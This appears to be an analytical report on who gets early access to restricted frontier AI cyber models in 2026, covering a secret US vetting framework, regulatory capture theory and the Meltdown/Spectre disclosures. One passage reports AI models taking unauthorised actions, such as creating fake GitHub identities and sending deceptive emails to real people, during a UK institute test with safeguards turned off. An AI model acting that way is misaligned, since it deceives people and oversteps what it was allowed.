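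### Who approves partners after the preview

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that future programmes would need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied this and called any meetings or testing "voluntary". Constantin (2026) repeated the claim a day later in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, but relied on CNBC's two sources, so this is not a second confirmation.

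The denial matches the text of the order, but not what happened in June. Lutnick's annex was a government list of permitted users, and Altman's memo described approval of individual customers. The official may have meant that a company could always refuse, but refusing would have been hard for OpenAI, which had just watched the government force its main competitor's best models offline. CNBC's account of June is therefore more convincing than the official's. There is less evidence about later models, mainly Anthropic's October rule on government review and a few reports about access for foreigners.

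One of CNBC's sources also said that a new body called Gold Eagle would give the White House control over which companies could use new models. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates its launch to 14 July and traces it to a different section of the order, which told officials to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House's launch announcement (2026) describes a body that collects reports of flaws, has them checked, sets priorities for fixing them and reduces duplicate scanning. It does not mention choosing who gets a model, so that claim rests on a single anonymous source.

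Gold Eagle would still have some of the information a good gatekeeper needs. If its staff know which software makers have serious unfixed flaws, they can estimate what a firm could still fix with a restricted model, which they couldn't learn from its reputation. But their records would be best for the infrastructure companies and open-source projects that already take part, and might not include a small supplier that had never reported a flaw.

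### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then. Any advantage they gained from reading the framework therefore began that day.

Accounts differ on which companies attended. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both could be right, since officials seem to have held more than one meeting. Companies that weren't invited had to rely on leaks because, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework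 under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the document.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) contains much of what leaked. A covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several offices share the review. Axios' sources could not say which organisations would qualify as trusted partners or whether foreign governments could.

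If the leak is accurate, the definition is looser than the order's definition, which depended on a measured level of cyber skill. A developer that doesn't know what counts as "state-of-the-art" can't tell whether officials will want to help choose its first customers.

The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is sensible for early access, since a developer cannot restrict a model to trusted partners once anyone can download it. The exemption could help or hurt competition. Nolan reports that some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they will face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

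On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the consumer group Public Citizen and the think tank R Street Institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories accept that some parts may have to stay confidential, but want to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies may distort the market, "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. This is a prediction about incentives, and they cite no case in which an official favoured a large developer, though the secrecy would make one hard to find.

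The signatories were mainly worried about small developers, but firms that want to use restricted models are in a similar position. In September The Information reported that would-be trusted partners were competing for places in a programme that people outside the administration did not understand. A firm that does not know whether officials care about certificates, patching speed or foreign ownership can't sensibly spend money on improving any of them, and might do better to hire a lobbyist.

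Early in September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Even if the suit succeeds, the public may not learn how officials applied the framework because, as CBS News notes, neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place.

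### Allies and the UK's testing institute

Nationality has been the clearest basis for the government's decisions so far. The directive of 12 June restricted foreigners, and Semafor described the organisations that Lutnick exempted as US institutions. Later in the year, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, a senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and had applied this policy to every new frontier model.

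Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this to a parliamentary committee, but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The policy thus seems to bar foreign access to some models and allow it for others, perhaps after US officials finish their tests.

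The institute has no widely used software to patch, so it needs early access for a different reason from a bank or a software maker. Its tests can reveal dangers that every later user should know about. Nolan reports that in July the institute recorded Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol taking 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. US officials could also cite the episode as a reason for caution, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards.

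Under a US-first rule, officials give American losses priority over everyone else's. That choice is defensible because a government owes its own citizens protection first. The rule is harder to defend as a way to protect the software Americans use, because much of it comes from abroad.

### Arguments for and against secrecy and government choice

The White House has not explained the secrecy. Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to exclude outside experts from the discussion, but there are plausible security reasons. If officials published the benchmark, a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which skills worry the US most. If they published the list of partners, attackers would learn which companies had a restricted model and target the one with the weakest defences.

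These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the names, but not the selection criteria. Attackers would gain very little from learning that a partner must serve critical infrastructure and pass an outside security test, and Anthropic has published roughly similar rules for its own tiers. Some applicants would tailor their applications to published criteria, but reviewers can check their claims.

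The best argument for letting the government choose is that officials know things developers do not. Semafor reported that the US was concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications company. An intelligence agency is much better placed than Anthropic to judge such a link. Officials also have no shares in the developer and no product to sell to the applicants, while CNBC noted that developers' own partner lists have often included major customers.

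But the government has its own interests. It uses these models itself, and in April officials worried that new users would take up computing power the government wanted. It has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the developers. The Pentagon designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical concerns about AI in war, Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic went to court. The officials who choose the users of Anthropic's models work for a government that is fighting the company, and nobody can check whether that affects their choices.

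Government review also delays defenders' access. At the rate Commey assumes, attackers have about a 7.5% chance of obtaining a substitute during a 30-day review. The government can use those weeks to secure its own systems, but other defenders can't. The delay matters more if foreign models are close behind. On the day of its July report, CNBC wrote that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 in overall performance, though it wasn't judging cyber skill. Stamos thought the restrictions on Anthropic were "about the dumbest thing" the administration could do if it wanted to beat China.

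Critics disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that rules for such an important technology should not be "secret, voluntary", which suggests he wants firmer ones. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told readers of Nolan's newsletter that the rules belong in a civilian agency the public can question, not in the national security apparatus.

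The government's special knowledge better justifies letting it exclude companies than letting it choose among them. Officials who know that a telecommunications company shares data with a hostile state have a good reason to keep it out. The same intelligence would not help them decide which of two acceptable software makers has more undiscovered flaws and the engineers to fix them. To decide that, they would need the firms' patching records and some idea of what each could do without the model, and there is no public sign that the government collects this information about applicants.

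### From the September accord to December

By early December the White House had apparently still not published the framework or any criteria for selecting trusted partners. The newer commitments concern how developers control their own models. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists voluntary promises to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check that monitoring, and accept audits and outside evaluations. Trump described this as self-policing.

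The signatories were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia, and they met officials again on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement on the meeting. The companies agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. These commitments don't determine who gets early access, but they could make access safer if the auditors check who can reach an unreleased model inside the company.

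In October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February. Officials are to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, so firms that were not included in the August briefing may be able to give their views.

Congress may take some of these decisions away from the White House. Trahan co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Nolan reports would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Civilian officials would still need grounds for choosing which applicants may use a model while it is restricted.

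## Why informal selection tends to favour established firms

Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials chose most of the first users of restricted models within weeks and without published criteria. When selection is this informal, the people choosing rely on what and whom they know, and outsiders have no rule to check their choices against. This tends to favour established firms. Favouritism is one reason, but some others would apply even if the gatekeepers were honest and careful.

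### Customers and investors

A developer that picks its own users suffers only part of the harm when it picks badly. If attackers break into hospital software because its maker never got the model, patients and hospitals are hurt most, and the developer may get some bad publicity. But the developer keeps all the profit from a customer pleased to get access.

In the earlier example, access was worth $65 million for the hospital-software maker and $30 million for the cloud giant. Suppose the developer gives harm to the public 1% of the weight it gives its own profit. The developer then values admitting the software maker at $650,000 and admitting the giant at $300,000. If the giant would also bring in more than $350,000 of extra profit, the developer does better by choosing the giant. A fairly small commercial tie can therefore outweigh a large difference in harm prevented.

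Investors can influence a developer without asking for anything, especially if they also supply chips or cloud capacity. The developer will need more money and computing capacity, so it has a reason to keep them happy. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all invested in Anthropic and were supplying it with chips or cloud capacity when it named its first partners.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to prefer its customers. A customer has signed a contract, and the developer may have records of how its staff use the public models. Both are evidence about l, the chance that admitting the firm causes a leak. To see whether money matters too, an outsider could compare large customers with small ones that have used the models for equally long. The developer knows both groups, so if it admitted large customers more often, better information would not explain the difference. A jump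 in a firm's spending just before admission is also suspicious, while a jump afterwards may only mean that it is paying for the restricted model.

### The cost of applying

The Pentagon's estimates for its contractors suggest that proving good security costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Firms that cannot justify the cost do not apply. Suppose that early access is worth 0.5% of a firm's annual revenue, that an application costs $100,000, and that every applicant has a 30% chance of success. A firm with revenue of $1 billion has an expected benefit of $1.5 million and applies. A firm with revenue of $40 million has an expected benefit of $60,000 and does not. Firms with revenue below about $67 million would not apply, however much harm they could prevent. The gatekeeper may never notice this effect, because its own figures would look fair, with 30% of applicants of every size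 admitted.

Economists have found the same problem in ordinary regulation. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman points out that it is expensive to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective, and that large firms can bear the cost far better than small innovators. He also thinks the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove many smaller banks out of business. He accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

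Firms that have already paid to meet a requirement may then defend it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Protection without Capture* (2004), quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on a US workplace standard for cotton dust. Once the large textile firms had complied, they stopped asking the government to change the standard, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. A company that already holds an expensive security certificate has a similar reason to support a rule that requires one.

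If the burden of applying is keeping small firms out, the applicants will be much larger on average than the firms that could benefit, and small firms will start applying when the gatekeeper makes proof easier to provide. Anthropic made it easier for small security-testing firms in October.

### Lobbying and changes of job

Lobbying is also mostly a fixed cost. If a campaign costs $200,000 and raises a firm's chance of admission by 20 percentage points, it pays only when access is worth more than $1 million. If access is worth 0.5% of a firm's revenue, only firms with revenue above $200 million would profit from lobbying, even if it worked equally well for smaller ones.

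Some lobbying gives the gatekeeper useful information. A power company may need an hour with the developer to explain why an obscure control program matters so much. But if only firms that can afford a lobbyist get that hour, the gatekeeper will hear only about their obscure programs.

When staff move between gatekeeper and applicant, they take knowledge and friendships with them. A former reviewer who now works at a bank knows which evidence convinces reviewers and whom to call. An official who came from a security company may trust old colleagues more than strangers, and an official who hopes to work there next has a reason not to offend it. The first two cases do not require anyone to act dishonestly.

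Informal selection can make a firm more likely to get early access after a meeting or a hire, even though neither its software nor its security has changed. To detect this, an outsider would need a dated log of meetings and job moves as well as the list of partners.

### Lists that start from the last list

A gatekeeper can save time by starting with the firms it chose last time. This is often reasonable, because somebody has already vetted them, but it can make an arbitrary choice last for years. Suppose that for each new model a gatekeeper keeps 90% of its current members and admits 10% of the firms outside. Two firms are equally good, but one is on the first list because somebody at the developer had a contact there. Five models later, that firm has a 66% chance of being a member and the other has 34%.

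Anthropic's October changes somewhat favoured established firms, because existing members of Project Glasswing kept access to their models without new approval. Outsiders cannot tell whether US officials also started from Anthropic's earlier list when they chose which institutions could use Claude Mythos 5 again in June.

If being on the existing list is itself an advantage, current members will keep their places while equally good applicants are rejected. The gap in acceptance rates will shrink when the gatekeeper makes everyone reapply on the same terms.

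### The familiarity effect

A gatekeeper that had few places and knew more about some applicants than others would admit known firms more often than unknown ones. This familiarity effect would occur even if the gatekeeper had no customers to please, faced no lobbying and had no earlier list.

Let merit be V, the expected net reduction in harm from admitting a firm, rescaled so that applicants have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Merit follows the same normal distribution among known and unknown firms. The gatekeeper sees only a signal, which is merit plus random noise that averages zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for known firms, which the gatekeeper has dealt with for years, and 2 for unknown firms, about which it has little more than an application form and a website.

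The gatekeeper should not take a noisy signal at face value. Most applicants are ordinary, so an unknown firm that looks brilliant is more likely to be a decent firm whose signal happened to come out high. The best estimate of merit therefore lies between the signal and the average of 0. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise,

best estimate = signal / (1 + σ²)

For a known firm, σ² is 0.25 and the best estimate is 0.8 times the signal. For an unknown firm, σ² is 4 and the best estimate is 0.2 times the signal. If the gatekeeper admits every firm whose best estimate is above 1, a known firm needs a signal above 1.25 and an unknown firm needs one above 5.

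Signals from unknown firms vary more, so more of them are very high, but this only partly offsets the higher bar these firms face. The signal's variance is 1 + σ², so its standard deviation is about 1.12 for known firms and 2.24 for unknown ones. To be selected, a known firm therefore needs a signal 1.12 standard deviations above average, while an unknown firm needs one 2.24 above.

| | Known firms | Unknown firms |
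|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best estimate of merit | 0.8 × signal | 0.2 × signal |
| Signal needed for admission | 1.25 | 5 |
| Share admitted | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Chance of admission if true merit is 2 | 93% | 7% |

Known firms get in about ten times as often as unknown ones, even though the two groups are equally good and the gatekeeper favours neither. An unknown firm with a merit of 2, which is better than about 98% of applicants, has a 7% chance of admission. A known firm has the same chance with a merit of 0.5, which is better than only about 69% of applicants. If 100 known and 900 unknown firms apply, the gatekeeper admits about 13 known firms and 11 unknown ones, although about 143 of the unknown firms have a true merit above 1.

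The gap depends on the assumed noise. If the gatekeeper halved the noise for unknown firms from 2 to 1, for example by averaging four independent assessments that each have a noise of 2, it would admit 7.9% of them instead of 1.3%. A gatekeeper can therefore reduce the familiarity effect by paying for better information about unknown firms, and it should if the extra merit it finds is worth more than the cost.

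The effect also depends on how scarce places are. If the gatekeeper admitted every firm with a best estimate above 0, half of each group would get in. If it refused only firms with an estimate below −1, it would admit 87% of known firms and 99% of unknown ones, because it would rarely have enough evidence against an unknown firm to refuse it. An identity check that most honest defenders pass, like the one for OpenAI's ordinary Trusted Access for Cyber tiers, sets a similarly low bar. A programme with 200 places for hundreds of thousands of possible users sets a very high one, so familiarity matters far more.

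Where this effect operates, a firm's chances depend on how much the gatekeeper knows about it, not on its size or spending. A five-person security company that has sent the developer good flaw reports for years should do about as well as an equally good multinational. An unknown firm's chances should also rise sharply once it passes a test the gatekeeper trusts.

### Capture theory

The best-known explanation attributes established firms' advantages to the regulator. In his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it mainly serves their interests. Later writers closely identified the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase there.

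In Carpenter's summary of Stigler's theory, large firms find it easier to win over legislators and officials because political action costs them relatively little and brings them large benefits. Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's true purpose from who gains and who loses, since its announced goals may be misleading.

The gatekeeper in the calculation above produces a partner list full of large companies even though nobody has captured it. The method would treat that list as good evidence that those companies had captured the gatekeeper. Carpenter's core objection is that Stigler was wrong to treat an advantage as sufficient evidence of capture, because a neutral regulator that learns from experience would create the same pattern.

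Capture and familiarity can also occur together. Suppose the gatekeeper quietly lowers its bar from 1 to 0.8 for known firms because some of them are good customers. It now admits 18.6% of them, against 1.3% of unknown firms. Favouritism accounts for 5.4 percentage points of the gap, and better information accounts for the other 11.9. An outsider who sees only the two admission rates can't tell how much each contributes.

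Economists who admire Stigler have also softened his claim. Peltzman insists that the general insight still holds, but Conversable Economist describes Peltzman's version as less absolute than Stigler's. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of essays edited by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues (2022), Richard Epstein argues that interest-group politics still thrives but that industry often comes second, and Cass Sunstein contributes a sceptical note on the theory.

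Carpenter later edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) with the historian David Moss. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they note that most people who allege capture don't try to establish it rigorously. That is a reason to be careful with the accusation, but a lack of proof doesn't clear a gatekeeper, because secrecy also makes capture hard to prove.

### Carpenter's model of a neutral regulator

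Carpenter bases his argument on a mathematical model of a regulator that decides when to approve a product. He mainly has in mind the FDA, which received more than 10,000 new drug applications after 1950 and approved over 1,500 new chemical compounds.

In the model, the regulator knows how many patients a drug would cure but not how dangerous it is. Clinical trials gradually provide evidence about harm, though chance affects the results. Patients want the drug soon, so delay hurts the regulator politically. But if the regulator approves a dangerous drug, it loses some of its reputation for protecting the public, and withdrawing the drug later does not restore it. Waiting for one more result is therefore useful, most of all when the regulator is very uncertain.

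The best policy is to approve the drug as soon as its estimated danger falls below a barrier. In simplified notation,

barrier = δA − value of waiting

where A is the benefit to the regulator of approving the drug and δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. As the trials go on, uncertainty shrinks, waiting becomes less valuable and the barrier rises towards δA, which makes approval easier.

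Carpenter then supposes that some firms make safer products than others, and that the regulator learns about each firm from its earlier applications. The variance of the regulator's estimate of a firm's safety is 1 for a firm it has never dealt with, and one-fifth for a firm with four approved drugs and no others under review. The regulator is therefore less uncertain about the second firm's next drug from the start, so the barrier is higher and approval comes sooner. Carpenter proves that, among equally safe firms, those with more past applications have shorter expected reviews. This holds even though he assumes a risk-neutral regulator.

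A familiar firm can overtake an unknown one even if its safety record is worse than average, provided the record is not too bad. The regulator must also be likely to approve the drug fairly early, because the advantage of familiarity fades as trial evidence accumulates.

Firms that arrive first also have an advantage in the model, because Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another. Suppose a disease has 100,000 patients and the first drug cures 40% of them. A second drug that cures 60% can then help only 36,000 of the remaining 60,000, so the regulator gains less from approving it than from approving the first. If the two drugs are equally dangerous and no others are on the way, the better drug has a longer expected review. Large firms often benefit because they can afford to enter new markets early. In an access programme, the first company from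 each industry could have a similar advantage. That would be sensible if the second company had fewer flaws left to fix, but not if the gatekeeper just felt that it had already taken care of the industry.

The model is about how quickly firms get approved, while a gatekeeper of restricted AI models mostly decides whether to approve them at all. When the access window is short, a slow approval differs little from a refusal, because a firm that waits three weeks longer than its rival misses all of a thirteen-day window.

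### Evidence from drug approval

Several studies Carpenter cites found the pattern his model predicts. Mary Olson (1997) examined drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 1992. After controlling for clinical factors and the priority the agency had given each drug, she found shorter approval times for firms with more employees, more research spending and more FDA applications. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1995 that firms with more submissions got shorter reviews. Carpenter's own 2002 research and a 2002 study by Margaret Kyle found that firms with more experience in a market entered it faster and more often, and that entry was slower and less likely where other drugs had entered first.

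These findings do not prove that familiarity was the cause. Firms with more applications are usually larger, so it is hard to separate the effect of the regulator's knowledge of a firm from the effect of the firm's political weight. Olson's data also covers only approved drugs, so it cannot show whether unknown firms were refused more often. This seriously limits how well the result applies to early access, where the main complaint is about firms that never get in.

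Olson and Carpenter also explain large firms' faster approvals differently. Olson thinks the regulator treats size and research spending as signs that a drug is probably good. If large firms do make better drugs, their faster approvals are partly a reward for quality. In Carpenter's account, the regulator approves a familiar firm's drug sooner even when it is no better than an unknown firm's. He concedes that distinguishing the two explanations would require data on the drugs' quality.

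He offers a test based on three predictions that capture theory does not make. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink, perhaps to nothing, once a researcher accounts for past applications. Reviewers should also respond strongly to a firm's safety record, and the order in which drugs arrive should matter more when patients are well organised.

Carpenter acknowledges that the model's main weakness is treating the flow of applications as fixed, when real firms choose what to submit. If firms submitted only good products, the regulator would have little to be uncertain about. He argues that a regulator that trusted every application would soon attract bad ones, so some uncertainty always remains.

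He also discusses how the result might change if officials were less rational. They would still favour familiar firms if experience made their judgments even slightly more accurate, but perhaps not if their first impression of a firm shaped all their later judgments. Staff turnover could further disadvantage small firms, because departing officials take their knowledge of little-known firms with them, while their replacements have already heard of the large ones. Developers and government offices that have run access programmes for less than a year have even less of this knowledge, so their decisions may depend heavily on how well known a firm is.

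### Who heard early about Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 a few technology companies had to decide who else to tell about Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in modern processors that put almost every computer user at risk. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and carries them out in advance. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces that a program can detect by timing later steps. A malicious program could use these traces to read other programs' data, including passwords. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) explains that cloud companies had particular reason to worry because their customers share machines, and Meltdown could let one customer spy on another.

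Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for security flaws, told Intel and other manufacturers about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in June 2017. It normally gives manufacturers 90 days before it publishes, but it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018 because the fixes were complicated. Defense Daily reports that, according to members of Congress, fewer than ten companies were part of the June disclosure. Intel (2018) told Congress in written answers that a core group then developed the fixes, and that Intel next gave "certain customers" the information they needed to test and install them, on condition that they kept it secret. Intel named none of these customers, but Digital Trends lists four that others had identified.

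| When they learned | Who |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD, Arm |
| Between June 2017 and January 2018 | Some Intel customers, reportedly including Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo and Alibaba |
| Around late October 2017 | Maintainers of the Linux kernel |
| Late December 2017 | Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system |
| On publication, 3 January 2018 | Smaller cloud companies such as Joyent, OVH, Packet, Scaleway and Linode, and the US government's cyber emergency team |

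The secret of the Meltdown and Spectre flaws came out six days early. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports how developers explained the leak in a panel discussion. Outsiders noticed that the Linux project was accepting changes that slowed computers down, which its founder, Linus Torvalds, normally resists, and they worked out that something must be badly wrong.

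The companies Intel left out had to protect their customers with incomplete information. Bryan Cantrill, Joyent's chief technology officer, complained that others had enjoyed "a six-month head start". According to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*, the French company Scaleway contacted Packet and OVH, and the three set up a chat channel to share news of fixes. Staff from Amazon's cloud business later joined. Divio, a small company that hosts websites, kept its customers' sites online but made them read-only. Three weeks later, its operating system still lacked some of the fixes.

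#### What Congress asked and what the companies answered

On 24 January, four Republican chairmen on the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They asked who had proposed the secrecy and why, when the companies had told the government's emergency team, and whether anyone had studied the effect on critical infrastructure and other technology companies. GeekWire reports that the letter cited a complaint by the security chief of DigitalOcean, another cloud provider. In February the Senate Commerce Committee (2018) sent its own questions to a dozen companies and objected that "a handful of Chinese customers" had learned of the flaws before the US government.

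Intel answered that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users. It argued that telling more technology companies would not have produced fixes faster and would have made a leak more likely. It had planned to brief governments before 9 January. It judged the danger to industrial control systems low because most of them do not run untrusted programs. When asked whether it had analysed the effect on other technology companies, Intel did not describe any estimate of the harm to those it left out. It replied that nobody was known to have exploited the flaws and that its approach was standard practice.

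None of the others took responsibility for that question either. Google said that it only finds flaws and notifies the manufacturers, who decide whom else to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. AMD had told nobody. Arm had worked with its customers, but it licenses designs and could not repair chips that other companies had made. Other software companies said the responsibility lay with the chip makers. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven had warned the government's emergency team or CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies coordinate disclosure of flaws.

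The Senate held a hearing in July. The committee's chairman, John Thune, said IBM was the only company that reported contacting the US government before publication, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*. Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018) reports that Arm had told some customers within ten days and that CERT/CC considered the delay in wider notification "probably too long".

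#### How good the selection was

Safety merit explains the core group's early access well, because nobody could repair the flaws without the chip makers and the main operating-system developers. Intel's argument about leaks is also sound in principle, and the secret did hold for about six months. It came out through public changes to Linux, not because a customer talked. That suggests Intel could safely have told a few more cloud companies, though not that it could have told hundreds.

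Giving early notice to some cloud companies and not others is harder to justify. Small providers also had to install the fixes, and their customers also shared machines. The extra months would have been more useful to a company whose engineers could prepare their own version of Linux than to one that had to wait for someone else's update, which would mainly have gained time to plan. Intel's published answers do not mention any such comparison between providers.

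Size alone doesn't explain who was left out, because Joyent belonged to Samsung. Jessie Frazelle, a Microsoft engineer on the panel, said that small cloud companies bought plenty of Intel hardware and still got no notice. She called the informed group an "exclusive club" with unclear boundaries. The selection could reflect a preference for Intel's biggest customers, or a judgment that telling a few large clouds protects the most people for each extra person who knows the secret. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how Intel ranked its customers and which ones it considered and rejected.

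The FreeBSD developers' experience is a reason not to assume favouritism. They had contacts at many of the companies involved but were told only about eleven days before publication. Benno Rice, a member of their core team, did not blame malice and thought the manufacturers had feared an early leak. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the panel, said the open-source community already had a working process for sharing news of software flaws, but that the companies had not followed it for reasons that remained unclear.

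## What a head start is worth, and what competition law says

Joyent's technology chief complained in 2018 that other cloud companies had been given a six-month head start on Meltdown and Spectre, but he did not say what it was worth to them. Early access to a restricted model is worth more when it lasts longer, when the partner may do more with the model, and when everyone else has worse substitutes. Under competition law, the size of this advantage usually matters less than who withheld the model and why.

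### How early access becomes a commercial advantage

A partner's most obvious gain is a safer product. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket about the antitrust risks of Project Glasswing, gives the example of Google, which could secure its browser while its competitors could not. She thinks rivals might be more exposed once the model becomes public, because they would still have flaws that Google had already fixed. The programme is meant to fix flaws, and Google's lead is a by-product, but a gatekeeper can get the fixes without the lead only by admitting competing browser makers at the same time.

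Security vendors can also build the model into what they sell. Anthropic expected its partners to use Mythos Preview for tasks such as penetration testing and securing endpoints (the laptops, phones and servers on a network). Protecting endpoints is CrowdStrike's main business, so it can improve its product through a permitted defensive use. This serves the programme's purpose if it makes the vendor's customers safer, but is a by-product if it mainly wins customers from an equally good rival. Singh suggests that regulators check whether partners use the model only to make their own systems more resilient, but strictly applied, that rule would stop a security vendor from using the model to protect anyone else.

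Partners also gain experience. By June, many were using Mythos Preview to check new code before release, according to Anthropic. Their early access also carried over to the next model. When Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, AWS offered it only to customers who already had Mythos Preview (AWS, 2026).

These are general-purpose models, so some of the experience has nothing to do with security. The payments company Stripe, an early tester of the public Fable 5, told Anthropic that the model had changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job Stripe thought would take a team more than two months by hand. A Glasswing partner could have saved similar amounts of work with Mythos Preview if nobody enforced the restriction to defensive uses.

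Early users can influence a model's development too. Partners in the GPT-5.6 preview helped OpenAI test its safeguards, and OpenAI wanted their feedback so it could block fewer legitimate requests. Better safeguards help every later user, which is a good reason to have a preview. But safeguards adjusted to the work of about 20 companies may fit those companies best. Anthropic also planned to work with leading security organisations on recommendations for disclosing flaws, updating software and setting standards in regulated industries. Singh worries that a group's best practices could become unofficial industry standards that keep newcomers out.

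The signal that a company was chosen for early access is purely a by-product, since it protects nobody. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic was helping ensure that "the defenders are the ones with the superior stack". A customer choosing between two security vendors might take that as a reason to prefer Palo Alto Networks.

### How long the head starts lasted

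The length of the Mythos Preview window depends on what counts as its end. Anthropic never planned to release that model to the public, so the window could end when a rival releases a comparable model, when Anthropic releases its own public version, or never. The table counts from the public announcements, which understates the head start for Mythos Preview because many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April.

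The last column converts each window into extra sales, using invented figures. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on some kind of security software and sign one-year contracts at an even pace through the year. A vendor with the restricted model wins an extra 10 of every 100 customers who choose during its head start. Its extra sales are $1 billion × 10% × days of head start / 365. The time needed to build a product doesn't change the result, as long as rivals start later and take equally long.

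| Restricted model | What ended the window | Days | Extra sales in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | General release, 9 July | 13 | $3.6m |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | $4.4m |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic's Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | $17m |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | 93 | $25m |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Nothing by 5 December, if only a version without cyber blocks counts | 242 | $66m |

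The sixteen-day figure comes from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5, which TestingCatalog reproduces. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step corporate attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to release a similar model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was therefore close to the Mythos Preview of early April but further behind the newer version.

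By July the gap had nearly closed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Mythos Preview. But these scores come from tests with reduced safeguards, and the public version blocks most requests of this kind. Fable 5 has the same limitation.

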